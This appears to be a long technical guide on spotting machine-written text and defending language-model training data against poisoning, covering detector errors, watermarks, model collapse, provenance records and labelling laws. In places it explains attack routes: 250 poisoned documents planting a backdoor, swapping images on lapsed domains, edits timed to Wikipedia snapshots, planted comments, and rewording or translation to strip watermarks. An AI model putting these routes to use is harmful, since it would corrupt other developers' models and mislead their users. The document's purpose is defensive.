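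Graphite, a search-marketing firm, measured false-positive rates of 1.4% to 1.8% for Pangram and two other commercial detectors on 15,700 articles dated before ChatGPT's release. The articles appear to come from a 2026 crawl, so their owners may have had years to revise them with a chatbot while keeping the original date. Pages saved before 2022 make a better test.

Many texts are partly human and partly machine-written, and detectors disagree about which of these to flag. In Desai and colleagues' smaller sample, the six strongest models correctly classified 96–99% of fully machine-written texts, but only 77–81% of texts in which a model had written or polished a person's ideas. Some of the edits were tiny. The lightest set changed a median of 2% of the words, and many people wouldn't call the result machine-written. Visokay and colleagues compared two detectors on essays that people had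 written with a model's help. The open Pangram detector flagged 94.2% and Binoculars flagged 34.1%.

Counting partly machine-written text also produces more false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and the commercial detector GPTZero on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI", but flagged many more when "mixed" labels also counted. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" labels and accepting less confident judgements raised the false-positive rate about tenfold. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) recommends choosing a detector for a specific use, and reports high false-positive rates even for Pangram when "AI text" is defined by something other than its origin.

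Liang and colleagues warned in 2023 that detectors were biased against people writing English as a second language. Detectors have improved a great deal since then, but a low overall error rate doesn't rule out a high rate for one group. A team with many non-native writers should run the detector on their work from before 2022 and count the false alarms.

In Visokay and colleagues' test, Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the non-English machine text, the open version of Pangram caught 36.3%, and Binoculars caught 15.1%. An earlier commercial version of Pangram caught all the machine text over 50 words in Dolezal and colleagues' test, which covered English and four other major languages. Developers of multilingual models may not get this result in smaller languages.

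In Dolezal and colleagues' test on passages of 11 to 50 words, the detector Binoculars caught 96.6% of machine text but also wrongly flagged 17.9% of human text. The web comments that Graf and colleagues planted were about this length on average. A detector that scores whole pages might miss such a comment if a person wrote the article above it.

Detection errors do more harm when they affect a person. A training pipeline loses little by discarding one good page, but a survey panel that wrongly flags someone may withhold their pay. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

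### Watermarks

A company that runs a language model can make the model's output easier to recognise by watermarking it during generation. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) introduced the best-known scheme. Before the model chooses each token, a secret rule sorts the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list based on the preceding tokens. The model then slightly favours green tokens. A reader won't notice, but anyone who knows the rule can check for the watermark by recreating the lists and counting the green tokens.

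*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the test as a z-score, which measures how far the count is above what chance would produce:

z = (g − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and a text of 200 tokens contains 140 green ones:

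expected by chance: 0.5 × 200 = 100  
typical variation: √(0.5 × 0.5 × 200) ≈ 7.1  
z = (140 − 100) ÷ 7.1 ≈ 5.7

Watermark detectors usually flag text when its z-score reaches 4. According to *REMARK-LLM* (2023), about 30 in a million unmarked documents reach that threshold. The real number is probably higher, because *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-score gives more false positives in practice than theory predicts.

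Watermarks are also hard to detect in short texts. If 70% of the tokens are green, a text needs 100 tokens to reach a z-score of 4, and a 50-token comment reaches only 2.8. A company can strengthen the watermark by favouring green tokens more, but this makes the writing worse. Generating several continuations at once and keeping the best one reduces this loss of quality. With this method, Kirchenbauer and colleagues got an average z-score above 5 from as few as 35 tokens.

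A watermark can carry over into a model trained on marked text. In *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025), the watermark's z-score fell from about 20 in the original text to about 6 in the new model's output, still above the detection threshold. A company could use this to find out whether someone had trained on its model's answers.

Google uses a related method called SynthID-Text, which changes how the model picks among likely words. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced that the company was adding the method to its own products. According to Nature Asia, one version slightly lowers writing quality in exchange for a stronger watermark, while the other is designed to leave quality unchanged. Google compared about 20 million live answers from its Gemini chatbot and found no loss of quality with the second version.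 That comparison did not test detection, which the researchers measured on publicly available models, where SynthID-Text did better than earlier methods.

Watermarks help identify text only from models whose operators add them. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out, and each company's detector recognises only that company's mark. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that watermarks can prevent misuse only if every major model has them. Rewording can also remove the mark: when they had another model repeatedly reword text with a green-list watermark, detection fell from 99.3% to 9.7% at a 1% false-positive rate. They also showed that an outsider can learn enough about the hidden rule to write text that falsely appears watermarked.

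A data team can use watermarks to remove ordinary chatbot text from companies that cooperate, which may be a large amount if laws require companies to label their output. But a missing watermark is no evidence that a person wrote the text, and an attacker has a strong reason to choose a model that doesn't add one.

### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any detector can perform, which depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a human-written text is in the set and the probability that a machine-written text is. It is 0 if humans and machines produce every text with the same probability and 1 if they never produce the same text.

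They measure detectors by AUROC, which is the chance that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The limit is:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Best possible AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 |

By the definition of total variation distance, a detector's sensitivity can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the distance between the distributions of machine and human text. Catching 90% of machine text while flagging 1% of human text therefore requires a distance of at least 0.89.

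Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to become harder as better models wrote more like people. In their tests, larger versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, did come closer to human text. But the simpler version of the limit also implies that if a detector catches 97% of machine text and flags 0.01% of human text, the total variation distance (TV) between the two is at least about 0.97. Machine and human writing therefore hardly overlapped in 2026, at least for ordinary output on Desai and colleagues' test texts. Developers now train models to be helpful assistants, which seems to give the models a recognisable style even as they become more capable.

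The limit on detection applies to any two sources, including a person and a model trained to imitate that person. An attacker who makes a model write like the users of a particular forum may get a much lower total variation distance (TV) from their writing than a chatbot's default style would give, which would make the fake posts harder to detect.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector can do much better when it has many texts from the same source. Unless the two sources write identically, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of their texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of texts grows. Suppose a detector flags 60% of machine texts and 40% of human ones, which makes it almost useless for a single text. Given 100 texts from one account, it would flag about 60 if a machine wrote them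 and about 40 if a person did. Classifying the account as a machine when more than half of its texts are flagged would be wrong about 2% of the time with 100 texts, and about 3 times in 100,000 with 400.

That calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, but Visokay and colleagues found that they cluster by website. If a site's template triggers the detector, checking 400 of its pages may repeat the same mistake 400 times. The team also needs to know which texts share a source, which an attacker can hide by spreading posts over many accounts.

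### How much of the web is machine-written

Recent estimates range from a tenth to a half, mostly because they cover different parts of the web.

| Study | Pages covered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 crawl | Generated or edited by AI | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, same crawl | The same | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 crawl | Significant signs of AI writing | 10% |
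| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in that crawl dated after ChatGPT's release | The same | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | Generated or assisted by AI | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles since early 2025 | Mainly generated by AI | About half |

The machine-written share is higher among new pages than in a whole crawl because a crawl also contains many pages from before 2022. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports Graphite's figure, which covers only articles and listicles of at least 100 words with a publication date. Dolezal and colleagues used the first copy of each page in the Internet Archive and tested its longest paragraph.

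Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They sampled heavily linked websites more often, so that they would have enough of them, and then adjusted the results to match the whole crawl. They also corrected for the detectors' mistakes. In its simplest form, this correction is:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

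If a detector flags 25% of pages, with a false-positive rate of 4.5% and a sensitivity of 72.5%, about 30% of the pages are actually machine-written. The statistical model makes similar corrections separately for different languages, page lengths and types of site.

In a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) made no such correction. They ran the same open Pangram model on 490,000 English pages, 10,000 from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. Their 10% is less than a third of Visokay and colleagues' figure for English, although the two snapshots were only about a month apart. Correcting for missed pages would explain little of the gap, since it would raise 10% to only about 13%, assuming a 1% false-positive rate and the sensitivity used above.

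The remaining difference probably comes from the threshold and the choice of text. Bestvater and colleagues set their threshold to match a commercial version of Pangram and tested all the text on a page. Visokay and colleagues extracted only the main text and left out pages with very little of it. Their stated uncertainty for the 24% figure, from 22.9% to 24.4%, doesn't cover choices like these. It seems safe to say that between a tenth and a third of English pages in a current crawl contain a substantial amount of machine writing, but not to give a more exact figure.

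Both teams found far less machine text on university and government sites than on .com sites. Visokay and colleagues put the shares at about 6% and 29.5%. They estimate that the overall share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. Graphite found no growth in the machine-written share of new articles over roughly the same period. Both findings can be true, because a steady flow of machine-written articles keeps raising the share of all pages. But the faster growth suggests that machine writing is also spreading to other kinds of page.

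None of these figures describes a finished training set. Filters that favour clear explanations could raise the share of machine-written text, and filters that remove spam could lower it, so a developer has to measure that share after filtering.

### Why a flag rarely identifies poison

Suppose that a million human documents contain 250 poisoned ones, the number that created a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A machine wrote all 250, and a detector catches every one of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the human documents:

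false alarms: 1% × 1,000,000 = 10,000  
correct flags: 250 ÷ (10,000 + 250) ≈ 2.4%

At most 2.4% of the flagged documents are poisoned, and the share is lower if the detector misses any poisoned documents. Reviewing every flagged document for one minute would take about 170 hours.

Even a perfect detector of machine text cannot separate poisoned documents from harmless ones that are also machine-written. If all the harmless documents were human-written, the 0.01% false-positive rate for clean English text would produce only 100 false alarms, and 71% of the flags would be right. But if 24% of the harmless documents are machine-written, a perfect detector would flag 240,000 of them along with the 250 poisoned ones.

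| Detector and data | Documents flagged | Share that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% false positives, other documents all human | 45,250 | 0.6% |
| 1% false positives, other documents all human | 10,250 | 2.4% |
| 0.01% false positives, other documents all human | 350 | 71% |
| No errors, 24% of other documents machine-written | 240,250 | 0.1% |

Deleting everything flagged in the last case would remove the machine-written poison, along with nearly a quarter of the data, but leave any poison that a person wrote.

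Flags are more informative in a small pool that the team already has reason to suspect. Suppose 2,000 ordinary pages and 250 poisoned ones discuss an obscure company, and 480 of the ordinary pages are machine-written. A detector that catches all the machine-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones would flag about 745 pages, about a third of them poisoned. The team could then check where those pages came from and whether many of them make the same unsupported claim.

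### What machine text does with no attacker present

Even harmless machine-written text could damage later models. In model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024, models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose quality and variety.

Draw 100 numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1, where variance measures how spread out the numbers are. Fit a new curve to those 100 numbers, draw 100 more from the new curve, and repeat. Each sample tends to miss the rarest values, and the standard fitting formula slightly underestimates the spread. With n numbers per generation:

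expected variance after t generations = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ  
after 100 generations: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37  
after 500 generations: 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

A small adjustment to the formula removes the average error, but the variance still drifts towards zero in most runs because later generations cannot recover lost values. In a language model, these might be unusual facts or minority dialects.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that this happens because each generation throws away the earlier data. Real developers can keep their human text and add machine text to it. In the bell-curve example, suppose that each generation adds 100 numbers to the pool and fits the next curve to everything collected so far. The second batch is half of the pool, the third is a third of it, and so on, so each new batch does less damage:

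expected variance = (1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/(4n))(1 − 1/(9n)) … (1 − 1/(t²n))

With n = 100, this stays at or above 0.98 no matter how many generations follow. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that collapse is unavoidable when machine text completely replaces real data, but reports that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

Researchers still disagree about how much protection this gives. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of machine text can cause collapse, and cites a proof that stability requires a sufficiently high share of real data. The disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in the literature. The strictest counts any increase in error caused by machine text, so a fall in variance from 1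 to 0.98 would qualify. Another defines collapse as the loss of rare cases, which a fall of that size would barely affect.

The bell-curve calculation also assumes that developers train on all the data they have kept. If a developer has a fixed token budget, new machine text may displace some of the older human text. *ForTIFAI* (2025) studies how model performance changes as the human share shrinks. Its experiments add machine text over six stages until real data makes up 15% of the total, and measure how many stages pass before performance drops below a set level.

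Developers can also check machine-written text before training on it, but unlabelled text from a web crawl doesn't get this check. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method in which a strong model supplies verified answers to selected machine-written questions. Each new model starts from the same base model and trains on all the verified data so far, so errors in one model's weights don't pass directly to the next.

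The web also differs from the simple examples because it contains text from many models. Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model collapses only if it trains on its own family's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies models that learn from mixtures of one another's text. Desai and colleagues found signs that some models already learn from other models' text, at least when developers train them on it deliberately. They asked three leading models which company's model had written each text, and those models attributed at least 89% of the texts from Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's answers.

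There is some evidence that the web is becoming less varied. Dolezal and colleagues found that machine-written pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human-written pages were. However, there appears to be no public evidence that machine text on the web has caused a deployed model to collapse. Models improved considerably between 2024 and 2026 while that text was spreading, although developers were also filtering their data and might have done even better with more human text. For now, collapse looks like a serious risk for teams that keep retraining on unchecked output, but the risk looks modest if they keep their older human data.

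### When tagging is worth its cost

Checking every document in a large training set with a commercial detector is very expensive. Desai and colleagues calculate that Pangram 4.1 costs $376 per 1,000 documents averaging 751 words, while GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, costs $27. Olmo 3's filtered web collection had 9.7 billion documents. If they were about that long:

Pangram 4.1: 9.7 million × $376 ≈ $3.6 billion  
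GPT-6.1 Sol: 9.7 million × $27 ≈ $260 million

A large customer would presumably negotiate a discount, but the open Pangram makes more sense at this scale. Visokay and colleagues processed about 30 texts a second with it, so 1,000 copies running in parallel could score the whole collection in under four days. However, it would make many more mistakes, particularly on multilingual pages.

A team can track how much machine text is coming in by testing only a sample. Scoring 10,000 random documents with Pangram 4.1 would cost about $3,800 and measure a share near 24% to within about 1 percentage point, not counting detector errors. Running the detector on pages saved before 2022 can show how large those errors are. Repeating the test after each filtering step would show whether the filters favour machine text.

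Tagging every item is most useful when someone has promised human work, such as a supplier of fine-tuning examples or a panel that sells written survey answers. These collections are small enough to check fully, and a high share of machine text is evidence that the supplier's description is wrong. Very short answers, however, are a poor basis for rejecting anyone. Pollsters should also consider privacy before sending answers to a frontier model. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the writers of 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews. The risk is much lower for people who have published little, since models mostly recognise writers whose work they have seen.

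A team that is mainly worried about model collapse can start by keeping an archive of pages crawled before 2022, which are almost entirely human-written and need no detector. For later pages, it can store each document's detector score, along with the detector's version and threshold, and use the scores to limit how often machine text appears in training. This keeps good documents that a detector flagged by mistake, and the team can score them again when a better detector comes out.

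## Recording and checking where data came from

Provenance is a checkable record of where an item came from, when the data team collected it and what anyone has done to it since. The team can often learn more from this record than from a detector, which can only estimate from a text's wording whether a machine wrote it. The record has to be checkable because an attacker can fake a date or publisher's name as easily as the text itself.

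### What to store when a page arrives

For each page, a crawler should store the raw file, the domain it connected to, the time and a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file x of any size into a 256-bit number:

h = H(x)

The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given file, so if someone recomputes the hash a year later and gets the stored value, the file hasn't changed. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so hashes for all 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's filtered web collection would need only about 310 gigabytes.

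The time recorded for each page should come from the crawler's own clock, because the dates printed on pages are unreliable. An attacker can backdate a new article to look like old background reporting, but the crawler can't have saved it before it was published. When Lu and Zhang used the crawl time as the cutoff, none of 10,000 retrieved articles came from after the forecast date. The crawl time only shows that a page existed by then, so a genuine old article that the crawler finds late will look newer than it is.

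Any rule about trusted publishers should likewise use the domain that the crawler recorded instead of the name on the article.

### Checking that an image is still the same

The maintainer of a dataset that lists the web addresses of images can publish each image's hash beside its address. Anyone who downloads the image later computes the hash again and discards the image if the two hashes differ. This stops split-view poisoning because the new owner of a lapsed domain can't make a different image with the old hash.

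It also rejects an image that a site has merely compressed again, resized or cropped, because each of these changes the file. Carlini and colleagues measured this cost on CC3M, using original images downloaded in 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash:

still matching: 1.1 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 38%  
rejected: 1.8 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 62%

Most of the rejected images were presumably harmless. A check based on perceptual hashes, which are similar for images that look alike, would accept many of them. But an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues don't recommend this check as a defence.

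A data team could instead apply the strict check only to images on domains re-registered since the list came out. This would catch the ordinary lapsed-domain attack and keep most re-encoded images. It would miss hacked sites and sites bought before their registration lapsed.

Hashes also have to be computed early, and people have to check them. If a maintainer computes the hashes years after compiling the list, any image that an attacker has already swapped in will pass the check. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, included hashes from the start, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

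### Giving editors time to undo bad edits

A hash can't help with a Wikipedia edit timed to a snapshot, because the snapshot is a faithful copy of a bad page. Carlini and colleagues propose copying articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker can't predict when the copy will happen. They put the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If Wikimedia spread the copying randomly over 24 hours, the chance of catching a bad edit would be roughly:

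2.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 10%

Under the existing system, an attacker who could reliably edit within an hour of the copy might succeed about a third of the time, because about a third of reversions take longer than that. Compared with that rate, copying in random order would prevent about two-thirds of the successes. It looks no better than the 6.5% success rate estimated for timed edits under the existing system only because that estimate was deliberately low. Random order would help less if the attacker had many accounts and kept restoring the edit.

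The other proposal is to hold the snapshot for a day and apply corrections before releasing it. Editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the number left in the snapshot by a factor of five. Only corrections from trusted editors should count, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text.

A data team that uses the later edit history to count the reverted versions in a snapshot can also replace them, without waiting for Wikimedia to do it. Using text that is a few weeks old hardly matters for a training run that takes months. A delay does much more harm to a forecaster that reads the news, since it often needs the newest articles.

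Delays work poorly on articles that few people watch and on Wikipedias with few moderators. They also don't help against an edit that looks correct to every human reader.

### Separating comments from the page

Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software either remove comments or give them their own filters, so that planted comments can't pass just because the article above them does.

Suppose the software recognised and removed 95% of comments. An attacker who previously needed about 6,300 posts to get 250 into the training set would now need 20 times as many:

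6,300 ÷ 0.05 = 126,000

Removing every comment would also remove useful discussion, and on a forum, visitors' posts are the main content. It seems better to store comments separately, with a label, and filter them more strictly. The team can then change which comments it keeps without crawling the page again.

Graf and colleagues also propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Most comment pages require an account, so the rule would affect few of them. But it would push attackers towards sites that require accounts, which software can often create.

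Finally, Graf and colleagues propose comparing successive crawls of a page and flagging any text that visitors have added since the previous crawl. Many flags would be false alarms, because honest people comment too, and pages new to the crawler have no earlier copy to compare. The comparison would probably be more useful across sites. If the same unsupported claim about a company appears in new comments on 300 unrelated blogs, it deserves a closer look. Graf and colleagues did not test any of these measures.

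### Signed feeds and Content Credentials

A crawler that uses HTTPS, the standard protocol for secure web connections, can confirm that it has reached a server for the right domain. But HTTPS protects only the connection, so someone who receives the saved page later has to trust the crawler's record.

A signed feed lets readers detect a changed word or a falsely added publisher's name, even if the article arrives through a reseller. The publisher signs each article's hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and readers check the signature with the publisher's public key, which anyone can have.

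For images, video and audio, the most widespread standard for signed records is C2PA, according to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026). The initials stand for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and the public name for the records is Content Credentials. Signing works like this:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator attaches statements to a file, for example that a generative model made it or that someone cropped it.
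2. The software computes hashes of the content and of each statement, and collects them in a "claim".
3. It signs the claim with a private key. A certificate connects the matching public key to a company or product.
4. A separate time-stamping service can add a signed time.
5. If another program edits the file, it can add a new signed claim that refers to the earlier one.

A verifier recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and confirms that the certificate comes from an approved authority. If everything matches, the verifier knows that whoever controlled the signing key made the signed statements, and that nobody has changed the signed content since. The certificate often identifies the maker of the camera or software rather than the person who used it.

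The verifier still has to trust the signer's equipment. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer showed that one camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture the camera hadn't taken.

The check fails if someone edits a signed picture without adding a new claim, but if they delete the whole record, the picture looks like any other unsigned file. A data team should therefore treat a failed check as a warning and a missing record as no evidence either way. It should also check the records before resizing images for training, because resizing will break them.

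C2PA helps much less with text, because copying a paragraph or converting a web page to plain text drops the file's metadata. Recorded domains and signed feeds are more useful for a language model's training set.

### How many credentials survive

Credentials are spreading, but there is little evidence on how many reach the people who need them. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach credentials to photographs taken with the built-in camera. TikTok claims to have tagged more than 3 billion videos as AI-made (Hamit, 2026, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*). That total also includes videos identified through watermarks, TikTok's own detection and creators' disclosures, so it doesn't show how often credentials worked.

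In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a video made with Sora, an OpenAI generator that attaches credentials, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real. This test doesn't show how often platforms strip credentials, because it used only one video and a platform may keep credentials without displaying them. A data team can measure the rate for its own sources by uploading signed test files, downloading them again and counting how many still have credentials that verify.

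### Following data through the pipeline

A team also needs to know what it has done to the data itself. In *AI Data Security* (2025), NSA, CISA, FBI and partners, a group of US, British, Australian and New Zealand security agencies, recommend a signed ledger to which people can add entries but not change old ones. One way to build such a ledger is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

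eₜ = H(eₜ₋₁ ‖ recordₜ)

Here eₜ is the hash of entry t and ‖ means "joined to". If someone secretly alters record 5, e₅ and every later hash change, so anyone who kept a copy of a later hash can detect the alteration. The agencies advise teams to store each altered item as a new entry, have the person who made the change sign it, and verify the database before every training run. If the check fails, the team should stop the run and audit the data.

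For a web page, a useful lineage record would include at least the following:

| What to record | Why it matters later |
|---|---|
| Domain and crawl time | To find everything collected from a site after it changed owner |
| Hash of the raw page | To show that nobody has altered the stored copy |
| Main text or comment | To recheck visitors' posts without recrawling |
| Versions of the extraction tool and filters | To repeat a decision, or find pages that a faulty filter let through |
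| Parent document | To trace a rewritten or translated text back to its source |
| Number of repetitions in training | To estimate how much of a bad page the model saw |

When a language model rewrites a web page, the new text has a different hash and no URL, so it is easy to lose track of the original. A false claim in the original often survives the rewriting. If the team later learns that the original was hostile, it can find the rewritten copy only through the lineage record.

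Existing datasets often lack basic information. In 2023, researchers in the Data Provenance Initiative, which traces datasets to their origins, audited more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning. They found that licence information on popular hosting sites was missing more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. A team that can't find a dataset's licence probably can't find out who wrote its examples either.

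Carlini and colleagues point out that a maintainer whose systems have been compromised could give different versions of a dataset to different users. They suggest a public log of each dataset's web addresses, captions and hashes, like the ones browsers use to catch false website certificates. Users could then confirm that they all received the same version.

Operators also need records of the pages that web-searching programs read, because the links in an answer can leave out sources. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so its researchers had to infer the other sources from the text of the answers. An operator can avoid this by logging every page the program retrieves, along with the page's hash and the time of retrieval.

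### Frozen collections, exclusion lists and agreement between sites

If an archive stores pages crawled before 2022, and not just their addresses, nobody can add new poison to it. It is also nearly free of chatbot text. Publishing a hash of the whole archive lets later users confirm that they have the same one. However, the archive keeps any poison that was already there, and it contains nothing about later events, so it is useless for forecasting the news.

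Exclusion lists can remove known hostile sites from newer data. Excluding the 191 sites on GDI's list cut the number of Claude's answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the hostile claim hardly changed (10 against 13). With so few pairs of answers, a change smaller than about 20 percentage points would not have stood out. The claims may also have reached Claude through sites that weren't on the list.

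Lists of sites to exclude need exact domains and regular updates. A rule that removed every site with "Pravda" in its name would also remove established Ukrainian and Slovak newspapers, and attackers can move their text to a new domain for a few dollars. The list should record when and why each site was added, so that someone can correct mistakes and search older data for sites identified later.

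For crawled data, the NSA, CISA, FBI and partners prefer checking whether sources agree to judging which domains to trust. For example, a developer could accept an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This makes a single lapsed domain much less useful to an attacker. However, the Pravda network alone has 88 websites, so a team has to count independent owners instead of addresses. It also has to count before deduplication, which deletes the copies that would show agreement. True information that appears on only one or two sites will fail the test.

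### Labelling laws

Laws now require many AI companies to supply a small part of this provenance, namely whether a machine made the content. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative systems to mark text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation adopted that July, amended the act. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

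Businesses that publish deepfakes must also label them visibly. The same applies to machine-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility (Loyens & Loeff, *AI Act Transparency Obligations*, 2026). Hamit reports that checking only spelling or grammar doesn't count as review. When this exception applies, the company that runs the generator must still mark its output.

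A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the European Commission has found no single technique good enough, so companies have to combine several. The code calls for signed, time-stamped metadata. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets this description. For text, the code requires a watermark only in free-form passages longer than 200 tokens, according to the law firm Freshfields.

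Web comments like those Graf and colleagues planted, at about 50 tokens, are too short to meet that threshold. Lu and Zhang's fabricated articles, at 350 to 500 words, would have been long enough. But Infostart points out that translating a text into another language and back can remove the mark, as rewording does.

By the end of July 2026, about 190 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission (2026). Signatories to the part on marking include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The published list doesn't include xAI, DeepSeek or Moonshot. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the law in the EU and show that their own methods are adequate.

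The Nation's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2* mentions similar rules or plans in China, South Korea, India and some US states. China's and California's laws differ from the EU's mainly in what they ask of platforms:

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force for AI providers | August 2026, or December 2026 for existing systems | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
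| Hidden mark required for | Text, images, audio and video | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video |
| Platforms' duties | Article 50 sets no general duty to check uploads | Check uploads for marks and label them | From 2027, show provenance data and not knowingly strip it |

China's rules require AI-made content to carry both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Platforms must distinguish between content with a hidden label, content the uploader has declared to be AI-made, and content the platform suspects is AI-made. A data team could usefully keep the same distinction, since these are different kinds of evidence. California's AI Transparency Act covers providers with more than a million monthly users. Its ban on stripping credentials could make them more common in crawled images, but it won't help with text.

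These laws help a data team mainly with recent output from companies that comply. The EU doesn't require anyone to mark content made before August 2026, so the machine-written text already on the web will stay unmarked.

### Official advice on data security

The agencies' 2025 guidance addresses poisoning more directly, but it is not legally binding. For datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, it recommends that hashes be published with the dataset and checked at download, and that maintainers recheck the addresses periodically. It also advises buyers to seek formal certification that a dataset or model contains no known compromised data. Such a certificate makes someone responsible for checking, but it doesn't cover compromised data that they fail to find.

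The agencies also suggest adding more clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' results, published a few months later, suggest that this does little against a backdoor, though it may still help against a general slant.

The agencies advise organisations that can't check their data thoroughly not to use web-crawled datasets until better ways of establishing trust exist. That would rule out most public training sets available to small developers. A more practical reading is that these organisations should avoid crawled data where a hidden failure would be dangerous, and otherwise choose a dataset with published hashes and processing records.

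### What a valid record can't establish

A signature shows where something came from, but the source may be lying or mistaken. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners say that Content Credentials give context but can't show that content is "true". Russian state media could sign every article they publish, and each signature would be valid. A signed feed from GlobeNewswire would have delivered the fake Walmart announcement of 2021 with a valid signature.

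Provenance still helps in such cases because it gives investigators somewhere to start. If a signed story turns out to be false, an operator can find other stories from the same source and give that source less weight. An attacker who wants to keep using a trusted source therefore risks losing its influence by planting a false story.

Most web pages are unsigned, and that will probably remain true for years, so a team that accepted only signed pages would lose nearly all its data. But if it treats signed and unsigned pages the same, attackers have no reason to sign theirs. The sensible course is to accept unsigned pages with restrictions that depend on how they will be used. A team building a pretraining set can include them but limit how often each site appears. A forecaster can read an unsigned report but require confirmation before changing a probability much.

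Strict rules also favour large publishers. Lu and Zhang's allow-list excluded about 81% of publishers without making forecasts less accurate. This is only weak evidence that those publishers were unnecessary, because the forecaster made such poor use of its news. A local paper or a specialist's blog may be the only good source on an obscure question. Removing it can create a data void, where hostile claims are most effective.

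Identity checks for authors would make it harder for one person to pose as many, but they could expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. A signed photograph may include the time, place and device, which could endanger a protester or a witness to a crime. Under the EU code, as summarized by IPTC, signatories should leave privacy-sensitive details out of the metadata unless those details are strictly necessary or the user asks for them.

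A signing key doesn't have to be attached to a legal name. An anonymous author could sign everything with the same key and build a reputation over several years, and readers could confirm that a new article came from the same keyholder. Because anyone can create a key for free, a team would have to give new keys little weight at first, as a forecasting tournament might do with new accounts. This protects anonymous authors better than an identity check, but it makes them wait for an audience, and a patient attacker could also build a reputation this way.

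## Limiting and repairing the damage once poison is in

Some hostile data will get past every check on its origin, because an attacker can build a good reputation before exploiting it. A team can limit the damage by combining its inputs so that a few of them can't decide the result. If a model has already been trained on poisoned data, the team has to find and remove the planted behaviour, which is much harder.

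### Averages that a few inputs can't move

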